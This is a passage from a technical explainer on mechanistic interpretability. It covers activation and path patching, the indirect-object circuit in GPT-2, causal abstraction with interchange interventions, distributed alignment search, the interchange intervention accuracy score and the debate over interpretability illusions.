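We can patch in either direction. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the answer, because everything else still carries the wrong information. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the state is necessary, because everything else still carries the right information. The two tests can give very different results. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. In one version C needs both, and in the other either one is enough.

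| Patch | C needs A and B: restoring | C needs A and B: damaging | C needs A or B: restoring | C needs A or B: damaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | no effect | answer lost | answer restored | no effect |
| B alone | no effect | answer lost | answer restored | no effect |
| C alone | answer restored | answer lost | answer restored | answer lost |

The last row also shows that restoring C brings back the answer without any repair to A or B. A state late in the network can be sufficient because it already contains the results of everything before it. Sufficiency also depends on what the two prompts share. In the indirect-object task, the corrupted prompt already supplies both names and makes a name the likely next word.

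We would want to run both tests on the twelve questions about the Eiffel Tower. Suppose a model has a shared state for the tower's location and has also memorised the answer to the most common wording of the question. Restoring the shared state would produce "Paris" for all twelve questions. Damaging it would change only eleven answers, because the model would still have the memorised answer to the twelfth.

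Ablation damages a network's activations without needing a second prompt for each run. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as one in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Carol gives a drink. This kept the information about grammar but removed the information about which name is repeated.

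### Mediation and path patching

Patching is a version of causal mediation analysis, which Geiger, in *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, traces to Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Pearl in 2001. Suppose a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure. The total effect is the change in risk from taking the drug. The indirect effect is the change in risk if a patient did not take the drug but had the blood pressure it would have given them. In a language model, the change of prompt corresponds to the drug and the patched activation corresponds to blood pressure. Doctors can only estimate what a patient's blood pressure would have been, but researchers can run the network on the other prompt and copy the activation exactly.

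This also explains why restoring and damaging a component can give different results. If every component just added its share to the output, both would give the same indirect effect. But when C needs both A and B, the effect through A depends on the state of B, so restoring A alone does not bring C back, while damaging A alone is enough to stop it.

An ordinary patch affects every later component, so it can't distinguish a head that acts on the output directly from one that acts through another head. Path patching can, because it sends the new value along chosen routes only. To test whether one head directly influences another, Wang and colleagues replaced the first head's output with its value from a sentence about three other people. They let the change reach the second head through the residual stream and the MLPs, but not through any other attention head. They then computed the layers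 after the second head as usual.

They worked backwards from the answer, first patching the direct path from each head to the logits. This identified three heads, in layers 9 and 10, that supported the right name. These "name movers" attend to a name and copy it to the output. They then patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Another round of patching found earlier heads that detect the repetition. The resulting circuit, meaning the set of components responsible for the behaviour, has 26 heads.

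### What a patch shows about sharing

One successful patch on one prompt shows that the site matters for that prompt. It does not distinguish a shared state from a list of answers, because patching a whole state works in both cases, as it did when List's states for "bat" and "rug" were swapped.

At some sites, patching will also change the answer whether or not the network has a shared state. Patching the stream at the landmark's name before the first layer has the same effect as typing a different landmark, so every answer will change even if the network has memorised each one. Patching the stream at the last token after the last layer inserts the other prompt's answer.

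To learn what a site contains, we can take the source and the base from different questions. Suppose we copy a state from "The Colosseum is in" into three prompts about the Eiffel Tower. The results would depend on the content of the state:

| Content of the patched state | "The Eiffel Tower is in" | "People near the Eiffel Tower speak" | "The Eiffel Tower is made of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which landmark it is | Rome | Italian | stone |
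| Which city it is in | Rome | Italian | iron |
| A finished answer | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| Nothing that the network uses | Paris | French | iron |

The first column can't separate the top three rows, and it is the only column that a single patch of the usual kind fills in. A shared state for the city would have to produce the second row, at the same site, over many prompts. It has to change several kinds of answer, and it also has to leave alone the answers that do not depend on the city. (A whole activation usually contains several of these things at once, so separating them may require interchange interventions on a subspace.)

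The indirect-object circuit passes part of this test. Wang and colleagues tested whether the heads that register the repeated name pass on the name itself or its position in the first clause. When they patched these heads with outputs from sentences that had different names but the repeated name in the same position, the logit difference fell by less than 8% of the drop they got from patching the four steering heads. When the patch came from sentences that changed the position signal, it fell by at least 88% of that drop. So these heads mostly pass on a position, and the same state works whichever names are in the sentence. If the network had memorised a list of name pairs, a state from a sentence about other people would have brought in the wrong answer.

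Knowing what the state represents also helps to predict mistakes. If the network detects a repeated name, repeating the correct name should cause errors. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before John hands something over, so that both names appeared twice. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%. The state is shared across names, but it doesn't represent who is giving the drink.

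All these experiments test one kind of output, a name after "to", so they don't show whether the model uses the same state to answer "Who gave the drink?" or to continue the story with "he" or "she". Averages can also hide a lack of sharing. A mean effect of 0.5 might come from a patch that half restores every answer, or from one that fully restores half of them and does nothing for the rest. Only the second pattern suggests that the model handles the two halves differently, so the results for each prompt are worth reporting.

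### Components that compensate

Wang and colleagues tested how important the name movers were by ablating all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do little copying in a normal run had taken over. The researchers suspect that this happens because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so trains the network to work without them.

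The tutorial measures a milder case. One name mover head contributes 2.99 to the logit difference of 3.55, so removing it should leave about 0.57. When the tutorial sets that head's output to zero, the logit difference falls only to 2.92, so other components make up nearly four-fifths of the loss. A backup head adds about 0.8, and a head that normally lowers the logit difference now lowers it by about 1 less.

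Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar figure of about 0.7 from other work, and note that the remaining 0.3 is usually large enough to see. Compensation still makes a failed damage test hard to interpret. If all twelve answers about the Eiffel Tower survived damage to a site, the network might not use that site, or it might have a backup. Restoring the state in a corrupted run helps, because a sufficient state brings back the answer even if a backup exists.

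Compensation also limits how much a circuit can explain. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their 26 heads, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. But they also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09. The circuit therefore leaves out some of what the model does on this task.

### States the network would not produce itself

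Patching combines two runs, and the result may be a state that no prompt would produce. Zhang and Nanda measured this problem for a popular way of corrupting prompts, which adds random noise to the embeddings of the important words. Causal tracing, a method for locating stored facts, corrupts prompts this way. In clean runs, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping the names kept this pattern, with the roles exchanged, but adding noise left their attention almost evenly divided, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the steering heads then recovered only 0.49 of the normalised logit difference, compared with 1.04 when the names were swapped. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words rather than adding noise wherever possible.

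Patching only part of an activation can still produce a state outside the network's natural range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometrical example. If the natural states for one kind of input fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin, combining the first coordinate of a state at (r, 0) with the second coordinate of a state at (0, r) gives (r, r). This patched state is about 1.41r from the centre, so it lies outside the disc even though both source states were in it. Grant and colleagues found that several common methods produce such departures. Many are harmless because the shift is in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. Others can activate a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs, and this pathway may even produce the expected answer.

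Recent work includes several checks for these problems. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) confirms that a run with nothing patched reproduces the original output exactly, which catches mistakes in the code. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the size of each disturbance with the natural variation between activations, and patches a neighbouring token as a control. Patching disturbed both tokens about equally but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, so disruption alone can't explain the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for evidence that restoring the state brings the behaviour back, ablating it removes the behaviour, patching unrelated states does neither, and the effects carry over to prompts not used to find the site.

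The size of the disturbance a patch causes does not, by itself, reliably reveal a false success. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to a patch, so the researchers could tell which patches succeeded only because of them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", these false successes were, if anything, closer to the network's natural states than the genuine successes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on unusual activity in individual neurons, though this check can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was more worrying. When the researchers used a method that learns its own patches, and kept it from using the directions that carry the real signal, about 30% of its successes on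 subject–verb agreement depended on activity outside the normal range.

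## Causal abstraction: testing whether a network follows an algorithm

To find out what a state is for, researchers need to predict what each swap should do, as with the Eiffel Tower questions. Causal abstraction gives a general way to make such predictions. Researchers write a simple algorithm, called the high-level model, with named variables. They make matching changes in the algorithm and the network, then check whether their outputs still match.

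### Algorithms as causal models

A causal model has a set of variables, each with its possible values, and one mechanism per variable. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. Computer programs, electronic circuits and neural networks all fit this definition. In a neural network, the variables are activations and the mechanisms are the weighted sums and simple functions that produce them.

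*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain two identical objects or both contain two different ones. Some researchers had argued that neural networks could not learn this task with unfamiliar objects.

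A circuit with seven variables solves the task. Four inputs, A1 to A4, stand for the objects and take the value 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal, and 0 otherwise. B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The output, C, is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal.

An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we fix B2 at 1, it no longer responds to A3 and A4, and C depends only on B1. An interchange intervention sets a variable in one run (the base run) to the value it has in another (the source run). In a network, this is the activation patching described earlier. Causal abstraction also does it in the algorithm.

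### The abstraction condition

Let L be the network (the low-level model), H the algorithm, and i an intervention on the network. Two translations connect them. The function τ turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω turns an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in a chosen set. On the left, we alter the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the alteration, make it in the algorithm and run that. Both routes have to lead to the same state.

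How strict the consistency condition is depends on which interventions the set contains. If researchers only vary the input and compare outputs, the network only has to give the same answers as the algorithm, which a lookup table can do. The condition is harder to meet when the set also includes changes to the variables between input and output. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) shows that several definitions in the literature share this condition, and proposes a stricter one under which each mechanism of the algorithm must have its own counterpart in the network.

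### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a small network that implements the circuit. It has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units, and one output. In the weight matrices below, each row lists the weights leaving one unit and each column lists the weights entering one unit.

```
W1 =  1 −1  0  0     W2 =  1 −1  1  0     W3 =   1
     −1  1  0  0           1 −1  1  0            1
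      0  0  1 −1          −1  1  0  1        −0.99
      0  0 −1  1          −1  1  0  1        −0.99
```

Every unit applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If we call the first hidden layer h1 to h4 and the second k1 to k4, multiplying out the matrices gives:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), k3 = h1 + h2, k4 = h3 + h4
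- Y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99 × k3 − 0.99 × k4)

With inputs of 0 and 1, the sum h1 + h2 is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and h3 + h4 does the same for the second pair. If exactly one pair matches, Y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Otherwise Y is 0. We translate a Y of 0 as C = 1, and anything above 0 as C = 0. The minus signs on the 0.99s matter because k3 and k4 are both 1 when both pairs differ, so positive weights would make Y 1.98 and give the wrong answer.

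The alignment map assigns h1 and h2 to B1, which is 1 when the two units are equal, and assigns h3 and h4 to B2 in the same way. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

Now take (0, 0, 1, 1) as the base and (1, 0, 1, 0) as the source, and give B1 its source value. In the network, this means copying h1 and h2 from the source run.

| Run | h1 to h4 | Y | Network's answer | B1 and B2 | Circuit's answer |
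|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Base with B1 from source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 |

In the altered run, k1 and k3 are 1 and k2 and k4 are 0, so Y is 0.01. The network and the circuit both answer 0, although the answer was 1 in both original runs. Copying a finished answer from one run to the other could not have produced this result.

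There are 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, so there are 256 such swaps for B1. The network and the circuit agree on all of them because the later layers depend on h1 and h2 only through their sum.

### Scoring an alignment

Large networks seldom agree with an algorithm every time, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction* that if the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy measured against the algorithm's outputs.

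In the toy network, the alignment above has an IIA of 100%. If we had assigned B1 to h1 alone, the network would agree with the circuit on 176 of the 256 swaps, an IIA of 69%. For example, when the source's first pair is (0, 1), the mismatch shows up in h2, so copying h1 does not transfer it.

Leaving the network alone would already score 50%, because in half of the swaps the source and the base have the same value of B1. An IIA therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, which depends on how often the swaps should change the answer.

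### Finding a variable that no neuron holds

In the hand-built network, we know which units to swap, but a trained network rarely stores a variable in its own set of units. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a trained network that performed the same equality task on new objects. No grouping of its neurons matched the circuit, but some dimensions of a rotated activation space did.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such a rotation. The researcher chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, and a place in the network, such as the residual stream at the last token after layer 10. DAS then learns a subspace at that place. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, who use the method to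 predict when a model will make mistakes, write the swap as

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

r_base and r_source are the activations from the two runs. The rows of Q are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying an activation by QᵀQ keeps only the part that lies in the subspace, and multiplying by I − QᵀQ keeps everything else. The new activation therefore has the source's value inside the subspace and the base's value outside it.

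If Q has a single row u, the formula becomes r_base + (u · r_source − u · r_base) u. In the invented landmark example, adding 4u to the Colosseum's activation was a swap of this kind, with the Eiffel Tower as the source.

The toy network also has such a direction, u = (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), which measures the sum of h1 and h2. For the base and source above, the swap changes the first layer from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The sum is 1, so Y is again 0.01. The direction u therefore holds B1, although neither neuron does. The network never reaches this state without the swap, since at least one of h1 and h2 is always 0. This doesn't affect the output here because the next layer uses only the sum.

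To learn Q, DAS starts from random directions and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a base and a source, and run the algorithm with the chosen variable swapped to find the answer it gives.
2. Make the corresponding swap in the network, using the current Q.
3. Adjust Q slightly to raise the probability that the altered network gives to the algorithm's answer.

The training loss is the average of −log p, where p is that probability. The value of −log p is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that training changes only the alignment and leaves the network and the algorithm fixed.

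Q can have millions of entries, so a high score on its training pairs is weak evidence. Researchers therefore measure IIA on other pairs, and a high score is stronger evidence when those pairs differ in kind from the training pairs, with new names, numbers or wording. Even then, how strong the evidence is depends on how flexible the alignment map is, and researchers disagree about this.

### Price tags in Alpaca

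Early uses of causal abstraction involved small networks trained for one task. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. They instructed the model to say yes if an item's price was within a given range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

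The researchers wrote down four algorithms. All four solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's answers alone could not favour one of them.

| Internal variable or variables | Best IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 |
| Whether the price is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 |
| The two limits together, as one interval | 0.72 |

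The algorithm with two true-or-false variables shows what a swap tests. In the base input, the price is 8.00 and the limits are 2.00 and 6.00, so the price is above the lower limit but not below the upper one. In the source input, the price is 1.00 and the limits are 3.00 and 7.00, so the price is below the upper limit but not above the lower one. The answer to both is "no". If we copy the value of "below the upper limit" from the source into the base, both variables are true, and the answer should become "yes".

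Wu and colleagues found that Alpaca usually behaved as the two algorithms with boundary checks predict. Scores for the other two algorithms were much closer to their random-rotation baselines, which were about 0.60, compared with about 0.50 for the boundary algorithms. The score of 0.90 is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy because a swap sometimes gave the model a better internal state than the one it had computed.

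DAS requires the researcher to choose the number of dimensions in advance. Wu and colleagues used an extension, Boundless DAS, that learns this number as well. In the successful runs, each variable took up only 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the task after training. A rotation learned with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 scored 0.95 when the limits were 2.51 and 5.51. Putting irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", lowered the best score only to 0.83. Alpaca's own accuracy was 0.84 in both cases. Stored answers about particular prices would not explain this, because the same subspace worked for prices and wordings that were not used to find it.

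Wu and colleagues also ran the search on a model of the same size with random weights, which could not do the task. The best score was 69%, barely above the 66% from always guessing the more common answer, and it fell to 0 under every change they made to the task. So a rotation with 16.8 million entries can find some apparent structure even where there is none, and this might not be clear from the score on the original task.

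On prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the best IIA was still 0.71, and the pattern of scores across layers and tokens resembled the original. Wu and colleagues infer that the model was probably using the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly missing the right answer.

### Which methods locate variables best

Results like these are hard to compare when each study uses its own task and score. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on the same models, prompts and algorithms. It includes a private set of test prompts, which for the indirect-object task contains names and objects absent from the public data.

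One of its tasks is multiple choice. A prompt might state that a box is brown, ask what colour a box is, and offer gray, black, white and brown as options A to D. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right option (fourth) and then looks up its letter (D). Suppose the right option in the source prompt is second and has the letter Q. Swapping in the source's position should change the base's answer to B, the letter of its own second option, while swapping in the source's letter should change it to Q. A method must separate the two variables to score well on both.

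The table gives IIA as a percentage for some of the benchmark's variables, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The multiple-choice and cities columns use Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. The addition column uses Meta's Llama-3.1 8B.

| What the method swaps | Position of the right option | Letter of the right option | Country of a city | Carried one in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
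| Subspace learned by DAS | 77 (93) | 95 (97) | 57 (67) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 84 (99) | 53 (65) | 47 (58) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 73 (90) | 49 (56) | 38 (55) |
| The whole activation | 44 (77) | 61 (100) | 49 (57) | 35 (45) |

DAS was the most accurate method overall. Mueller and colleagues do not find this surprising, because only DAS uses the algorithm to build its features, while the other methods use it only to select existing ones. Selecting ordinary neurons worked fairly well, and selecting sparse autoencoder features worked no better. Replacing the whole activation gave a perfect score for the letter at one layer because this also replaced the letter. Its average score was low because it cannot replace the letter without also replacing the position.

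Mueller and colleagues also returned to the four heads in GPT-2 small that steer the model away from the repeated name. Three aligned best with the position of that name and the fourth with the name itself. Swapping learned subspaces of the heads' outputs matched the algorithm more closely than swapping whole heads.

The benchmark's clearest failure was the carried one in addition. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the school method carries a one. If we copy in the carry from 30 + 47, which has none, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Scores were at chance for Gemma and only slightly encouraging for Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have a variable for the carry, or may store it in a way that no flat subspace captures. We cannot tell from a low IIA which is true, and Wu and colleagues make the same point about their own method.

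A later competition on the benchmark tested more flexible maps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team improved the scores significantly with non-linear or low-dimensional projections.

### Faster searches and shorter specifications

DAS learns a separate subspace for each candidate place, so searching every layer of a model is slow. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) narrows the search by comparing effects on the output. For many pairs of inputs, the method swaps the value of a variable in the algorithm and records how the output changes. It then does the same for every candidate place in the network. If a place holds the variable, swapping its contents should change the output in similar ways.

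To match the records, they use optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving material from one set of locations to another with the smallest total penalty. Each variable has a fixed amount of material to distribute among the places, and the penalty for moving it is larger when the records differ more. The places that receive the most material are the best candidates. No step requires training a rotation.

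On the equality task, with a small trained network, this method reached an IIA of 0.993 in about 4 seconds, while DAS reached 0.997 in about 184 seconds. On the benchmark's multiple-choice task, DAS gave the best average, 0.896, but took 510 minutes. When Chang and colleagues used their method to choose the layer and DAS to learn the subspace there, the average was 0.875 and the whole process took 25 minutes. Their method therefore speeds up the search for a variable without changing the standard of success.

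Another drawback is that someone has to write the algorithm. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that IIA uses only the algorithm's answer after a swap, not its inner workings. They replace the algorithm with two simpler things, a list of the answers that the variable can lead to and a rule for which of them a swap should produce. For the position of the right option, the list is the prompt's four labels in order, and the rule is that the base should take on the source's position. The method gets each target from the network's probabilities for the listed answers, so nobody has to specify how a model finds the right option, or even which option is right.

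With the same data and amount of training, this method and DAS performed about equally well on the multiple-choice task. Carefully matching the prompt pairs also made little difference. Training on random pairs from 383 prompts gave an IIA of 90.8%, compared with 91.4% for matched pairs with known answers.

Training a subspace on the network's own answers matters most when those answers are wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on school science questions and then copied states from questions that Gemma had answered wrongly. The copied state made Gemma give the same wrong answer on the base question 85.9% of the time with a subspace trained on the model's own probabilities, but only 72.1% of the time with one trained on the correct answers. Correct answers describe the task rather than the state of the model, which a swap is supposed to reveal.

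The approach did worse than DAS at separating the attributes of cities, where Gemma spreads its probability over many answers. Listing the possible answers for the carried one requires working out the sum, so the shortcut saves little work. A list of answers is also a weaker claim than an algorithm, because it leaves open how the variable gets its value and what else depends on it.

### Intermediate variables as shared causes

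An intermediate variable in a causal model is a precise version of the common cause that Davies's condition requires. In the equality circuit, B1 is 1 for eight of the sixteen inputs. C is computed only from B1 and B2, so B1 plays the same role in computing C whichever of the eight inputs set it to 1.

Another causal model of the same task has no intermediate variables and looks up C in a sixteen-row table. The two models give the same answer for every input, but only the circuit has a B1 to intervene on.

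Suppose a network memorises the table, with one hidden unit for each of the sixteen inputs. If we copy its hidden layer from (1, 0, 1, 0) into the run on (0, 0, 1, 1), it outputs 1, the stored answer for the source. The circuit outputs 0 when we replace B1 with its value from the source. The network matches the circuit on only half of the 256 pairs, even though it gets every ordinary input right.

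Syst and List, the two readers of three-letter strings, also correspond to different causal models. Syst's model has three intermediate variables, one per letter, with five values each, while List's has a single variable with 125 values. For the twelve questions about the Eiffel Tower, the model needs a variable for the city, which lies between the landmark and every answer that depends on the city.

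The mechanism that sets such a variable can be a lookup table. Mueller and colleagues use one to set the position of the right option in their algorithm, because they are interested only in what happens afterwards. A variable for the Eiffel Tower's city would also need a lookup table, since nothing about the name determines that the tower is in Paris. A model that had memorised the fact once could therefore still have a high IIA for that variable.

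What looks like one shared state can also be several separate states. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports perfect alignments for two relations, equality and entailment between words (as "puppy" entails "dog"). The researchers could break the entailment subspace down into parts that identified the individual words, but they could not break the equality subspace down into representations of the two objects. Only the equality result therefore shows a state that records a relation regardless of which items it relates. In the entailment case, the network may instead keep track of which words it received and work out the relation later.

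Sharing can also be partial. Muratore and Mathis tested the subspace for the position of the right option on questions with different option labels. With lowercase letters in both prompts, every swap had the predicted effect. Copying from a prompt with digits as labels into one with the original letters also worked 92–96% of the time, so the state does not depend on the source's labels. But when the base prompt had digits, the answer followed the source only 45–49% of the time, although Gemma answered 95% of such questions correctly. The position state is therefore a common cause of the answers to questions with letters, but something else in the network also contributes when the labels are digits.

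## When an intervention test passes for the wrong reason

A high IIA means that a network responds to swaps as an algorithm predicts. The network may still lack the algorithm's shared states, because a swap can produce the predicted answer for other reasons, and even a pure lookup table can pass the test.

### A lookup table with a perfect score

An invented network pronounces the 125 three-letter strings as List does, with one entry for each, stored in its own hidden unit. The unit for "bat" outputs 1 when the input is "bat" and 0 otherwise, and the other units work in the same way. The output has three slots, each with scores for the five possible sounds. For the input "bat", its unit adds 1 to the score of "b" in the first slot, "a" in the second and "t" in the third. The network pronounces the highest-scoring sound in each slot.

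To look for a state that represents the first letter, let w_b be the sum of the 25 units for strings that begin with "b". In other words, w_b has a 1 for each of those units and a 0 for the rest. If we define w_f, w_h, w_l and w_r in the same way, the five vectors span a five-dimensional subspace. Now take "bat" as the base and "hen" as the source, and swap the contents of this subspace. The part of the "bat" activation that lies in the subspace is w_b/25, and the corresponding part for "hen" is w_h/25, so the swap gives

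r_new = r_bat − w_b/25 + w_h/25

| Contribution | First slot | Second slot | Third slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit for "bat" | b: 1 | a: 1 | t: 1 |
| −w_b/25 | b: −1 | every vowel: −0.2 | every final letter: −0.2 |
| +w_h/25 | h: 1 | every vowel: 0.2 | every final letter: 0.2 |
| Total | h: 1 | a: 1 | t: 1 |

The figure is 0.2 because each vowel occurs in five of the 25 strings that begin with "b". The contributions to the last two slots cancel, and the network outputs "hat". The same arithmetic works for all 15,625 pairs of base and source, so the IIA is 100%. The second and third letters have subspaces of the same kind. By this test alone, the table implements the three-variable algorithm of Syst, the rule-following reader.

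The swap works because the readout is linear. After the swap, the unit for "bat" is still at 0.96, while each of the "h" units, including the one for "hat", is at 0.04. If the readout ignored every value below 0.5, the network would still output "bat". A linear readout adds up the 25 small values, which together count as much as a single unit at 1.

The readout takes the first sound from the subspace on every ordinary run, so the subspace is a real part of how this network works. On the input side, however, the network has no shared mechanism, because 25 separate units feed the direction w_b, each for its own string. An interchange intervention overwrites the state and tests what the later layers do with it, so it cannot show whether different inputs reach that state by a common route. Davies's condition requires a common mechanism all the way from the letter to the sound.

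Two other experiments show that the network is a lookup table. If we delete its unit for "bat", it fails on one string, whereas Syst fails on 25 strings if we delete its rule for "b". If we never train the network on "bat", it has no unit for that string, so every hidden unit outputs 0 and the network has no answer. Syst would still work out "bat" from rules it had learned on other strings.

But the deletion has to remove the right thing. If we delete the direction w_b instead of a unit, all 25 "b" strings lose their first sound and the other 100 are unaffected, which is the same result as deleting a rule from Syst. We know that this network stores its answers in single units because we built it that way. In a trained network, nobody knows beforehand which parts to delete, so testing an untaught string is more dependable.

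### Swaps that open an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe swaps that succeed through a subspace the network does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units take the values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the middle unit plus the last one. The first unit is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The middle unit is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it were not always 0, so only the last unit carries x to the output.

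Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. We swap along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the disconnected unit and the dormant one. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped the unit that carries the signal. But that unit still has its value of 1. The swap took the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected unit and wrote half of it into the dormant unit.

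Transformers have many disconnected directions. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations affect nothing later. Makelov and his co-authors used DAS on the indirect-object task to learn a direction in one such layer that was supposed to carry the position of the repeated name. The layer lies between the heads that send this signal and the heads that use it, but earlier work had found that the layer contributes little. For comparison, they also learned a direction in the residual stream.

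| What they swapped | Fall in the logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% would mean the model no longer preferred either name, and the negative figure means the swap slightly increased its preference for the right name. Swapping one direction in the MLP layer removes nearly half of the model's preference, but swapping the whole layer, which includes that direction, does not reduce it at all. Most of the MLP direction's effect also disappears when its disconnected part is removed, while the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues expect the same problem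 in any MLP layer between two components that pass a feature from one to the other.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same check to the unit that carries the signal in the copying network. The output responds only to movement along (0, 2, 1), so the readable part of that unit's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along this part moves the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the full change, so the check would reject the genuine direction too.

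The 20% depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length. By the same calculation, the illusory direction keeps 40%. If we rescale both readable parts to length one, they are the same direction, and patching along it gives the full 5. A network with a single output has only one readable direction, so this check cannot distinguish a genuine direction from an illusory one there. GPT-2's MLP layer has up to 768 readable dimensions, and the check did separate the two learned directions there.

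The reply seems right that a genuine representation will usually have some disconnected part, because earlier layers produce variation in many directions, including some that later layers may ignore. Wu and colleagues also argue that flipping 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the answers right. The original paper had anticipated this objection. Several components contribute to the same signal, so one that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely flips an answer alone.

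Part of the dispute is about how to describe the network. Both sides accept that rotating the hidden layer of the copying network can make the illusory direction play the role of the genuine one. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the neurons of an MLP layer with the residual stream. For the question of shared states, the row for the whole layer matters most. If swapping everything in a layer doesn't change the answers, that layer is not where they get their common value on ordinary runs, unless two parts of it happen to cancel exactly.

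### Maps that can fit anything

DAS uses a rotation, so it can find only flat subspaces. A network might store a variable in some curved arrangement, and a more flexible alignment map could find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on flexibility, the test becomes empty. If the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

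- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the map can compute the algorithm itself. Every input has its own activation, so the map can assign each activation the value that the algorithm's variable takes for that input. After a swap, it can produce an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce the outputs.

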